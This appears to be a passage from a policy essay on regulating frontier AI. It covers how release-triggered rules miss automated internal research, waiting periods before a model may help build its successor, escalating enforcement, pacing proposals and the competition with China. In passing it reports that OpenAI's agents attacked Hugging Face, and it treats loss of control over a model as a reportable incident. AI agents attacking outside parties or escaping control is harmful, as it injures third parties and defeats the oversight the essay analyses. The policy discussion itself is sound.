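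A rule triggered by release would not apply, because the company has released nothing. The MONITOR Act's approval, SB 53's release report and the compulsory tests in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill are all required only when a company gives other people access to a model. The company could keep the January model private permanently and apply for permission only for a later one. Officials might correctly judge that later model safe for customers, but they would have had no say in the research that produced it.

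The delay could be long enough to matter. Suppose the first successor takes three months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The company would have its third successor after 5¼ months. If it released only that one, officials would see just one of the four models, and only after the company had built them all.

Disclosure rules apply earlier. California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to report catastrophic risk from internal use, and the revision would add audits of self-improvement. Officials would then know about the project, but the commerce secretary could stop it under the FRONTIER Act only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Fast research that has harmed nobody is weak evidence of such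 a risk.

The SAFE AI Act would impose conditions on the research itself. Evaluators would test the January model before the company started using it, and CAISI could require human review of its experiments or limits on its compute. But if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of these powers would start in July 2028. Until then the government would have only the emergency order, as under the FRONTIER Act.

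Except for the superintelligence bill, the other rules would have less effect. That bill could make the model illegal as soon as it greatly accelerated AI research, whatever the company did with it. Restrictions on chips and data centres might limit how many copies the company could run. Liability would matter once the copies harmed someone outside the company, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

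In an essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could be used to help develop its successors, so that people could study it first. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for its own frontier models, with an exception for safety work.

| Wait before each model may do research | Time until the third successor |
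|---|---|
| None | 5.3 months |
| 14 days | 6.6 months |
| 90 days | 14.1 months |

The calculation assumes that no work on the next model happens during a wait. The company's staff and older models would keep working, so the real delay would be shorter. A fixed wait has a greater proportional effect as models get faster, because it limits the company to about four such generations a year. The company's easiest way to avoid the wait would be to improve the January model in small steps and argue that it was still the same model. Congress would have to specify how large a change starts a new wait, much as an agency that licenses models has to decide which updates need a new licence.

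### Combining rules and escalating penalties

No single rule covers the whole scenario, so lawmakers usually combine several. Reports show officials where to look, evaluators check whether the reports are true, and a standard gives the evaluators something to enforce. Liability can add pressure, as long as passing an official test does not protect a company from every lawsuit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one blueprint for AI rules, argues that liability for severe harm, without a blanket exemption, would give the other duties consequences. It also warns that approval before release will have force only if CAISI has enough staff to keep up with the models. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing might be quicker and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

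*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, contains the best-known theory of how to escalate enforcement. They imagined enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, an official tries to persuade a company to comply. If it keeps refusing, the official sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company cooperates, the official moves back down.

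Persuasion takes few resources, and most companies have some desire to obey the law. But Ayres and Braithwaite thought persuasion works best when everyone knows a severe penalty is available. They also thought an agency with only one drastic penalty is weak, because companies can guess that officials will almost never use it.

A pyramid for frontier AI might start with a request to repair a safeguard, then move up to a formal order, daily fines, limits on what the model may do, and finally suspension. California has little above the lower levels, since its fines stop at $1 million per violation. In June 2026 the federal government had little below the upper levels. When Anthropic refused a request to withdraw its models, officials went straight to an order that cut off every user.

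Anthropic's own draft bill would make the top of the pyramid harder to reach. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. A judge would protect developers from an arbitrary order like the one Anthropic received in June. But in the internal-use scenario, the government might be unable to prove the risk until very late. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

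Escalating penalties after a breach can prevent only later breaches. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of a serious breach each year, and punishment after the first breach reduces this to 1%. Over ten years, the expected number of breaches falls from 1 to about 0.7, but the chance of at least one stays at 65%. That is a useful improvement if each breach leaks customers' data, but if the first one releases a pandemic virus, the penalties come too late to prevent the harm.

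Fear of the penalties might prevent some first breaches, but it does less to prevent accidents that a company fails to foresee and little to deter a company that expects to win the race by cheating once. For dangers of this kind, a government can begin near the top of the pyramid, by requiring approval first and relaxing the conditions for developers with a good record. Braithwaite treats starting at the bottom as a presumption that officials may set aside in serious cases.

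A government can also tighten restraints after warning signs, before anyone is hurt. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counted a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident even if it caused no injury. Under such a rule, an attack like the one on Hugging Face could lead to closer inspection of every developer that uses similar agents. This approach works only if smaller failures come before a large one and resemble it.

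### Slowing down or relying on lighter rules

Proposals to pace AI development would impose conditions before any breach. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability appear, in one country or internationally. The term became popular through a July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask it to slow that research immediately.

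Besides the waiting period, Amodei wants risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent evaluators with "employee-like access", and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

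OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and he expects AI to speed up its own development as early as 2027. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* notes that he has not said where the first limit should be. Companies can easily support a limit with no number, so the proposal's endorsements are weak evidence that they would accept a limit that affected their next model.

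Some critics think these plans are too weak. Representative Casar answered Amodei's essay by calling again for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic wants to set an example of safety while racing to superintelligence, and that its racing encourages others to race too. AP reports that a new group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development and has modelled its campaign on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. Its director thinks a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

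Others think lighter rules are enough. President Trump favours the voluntary accord that he signed with AI companies in September and described as "morally binding". A White House team has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The trade group CCIA wants one light national standard to replace the various state laws. It estimates that overriding them would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, an estimate based on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

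The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, makes a better objection to pacing, which is that officials who can halt a model may misuse the power and large companies may shape the rules to keep competitors out. The first danger is real, since a court found in August 2026 that the punishment of Anthropic was unlawful. That is a reason to require published evidence, short deadlines and quick appeals, which would address much of the worry about arbitrary orders while keeping the power to stop a dangerous model.

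Much of the argument concerns China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones closely. Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods and sometimes obtain secrets. If American companies held back their releases for six months, Chinese companies would therefore lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the American lead, and that limits on compute or on automated research would reduce it but probably not eliminate it.

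If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer that gave up half its compute would lose the equivalent of roughly 4.6 months of algorithmic progress. The loss would be larger if having fewer chips also slowed the search for better algorithms. The estimate for release delays assumes that companies can protect the models they hold back from theft, since a laboratory that stole the weights would not have to wait for a release.

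Lighter rules may therefore be enough for dangers that evaluators can find in a finished model and developers can repair before anyone is hurt. Such rules are less suited to automated research, because a company could develop several generations of models before an ordinary audit. The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's waiting period both address that problem, but evaluators would need access to the new model during the 90 days. Otherwise officials would learn little about its dangers from the wait, and the company's competitors would gain three months.
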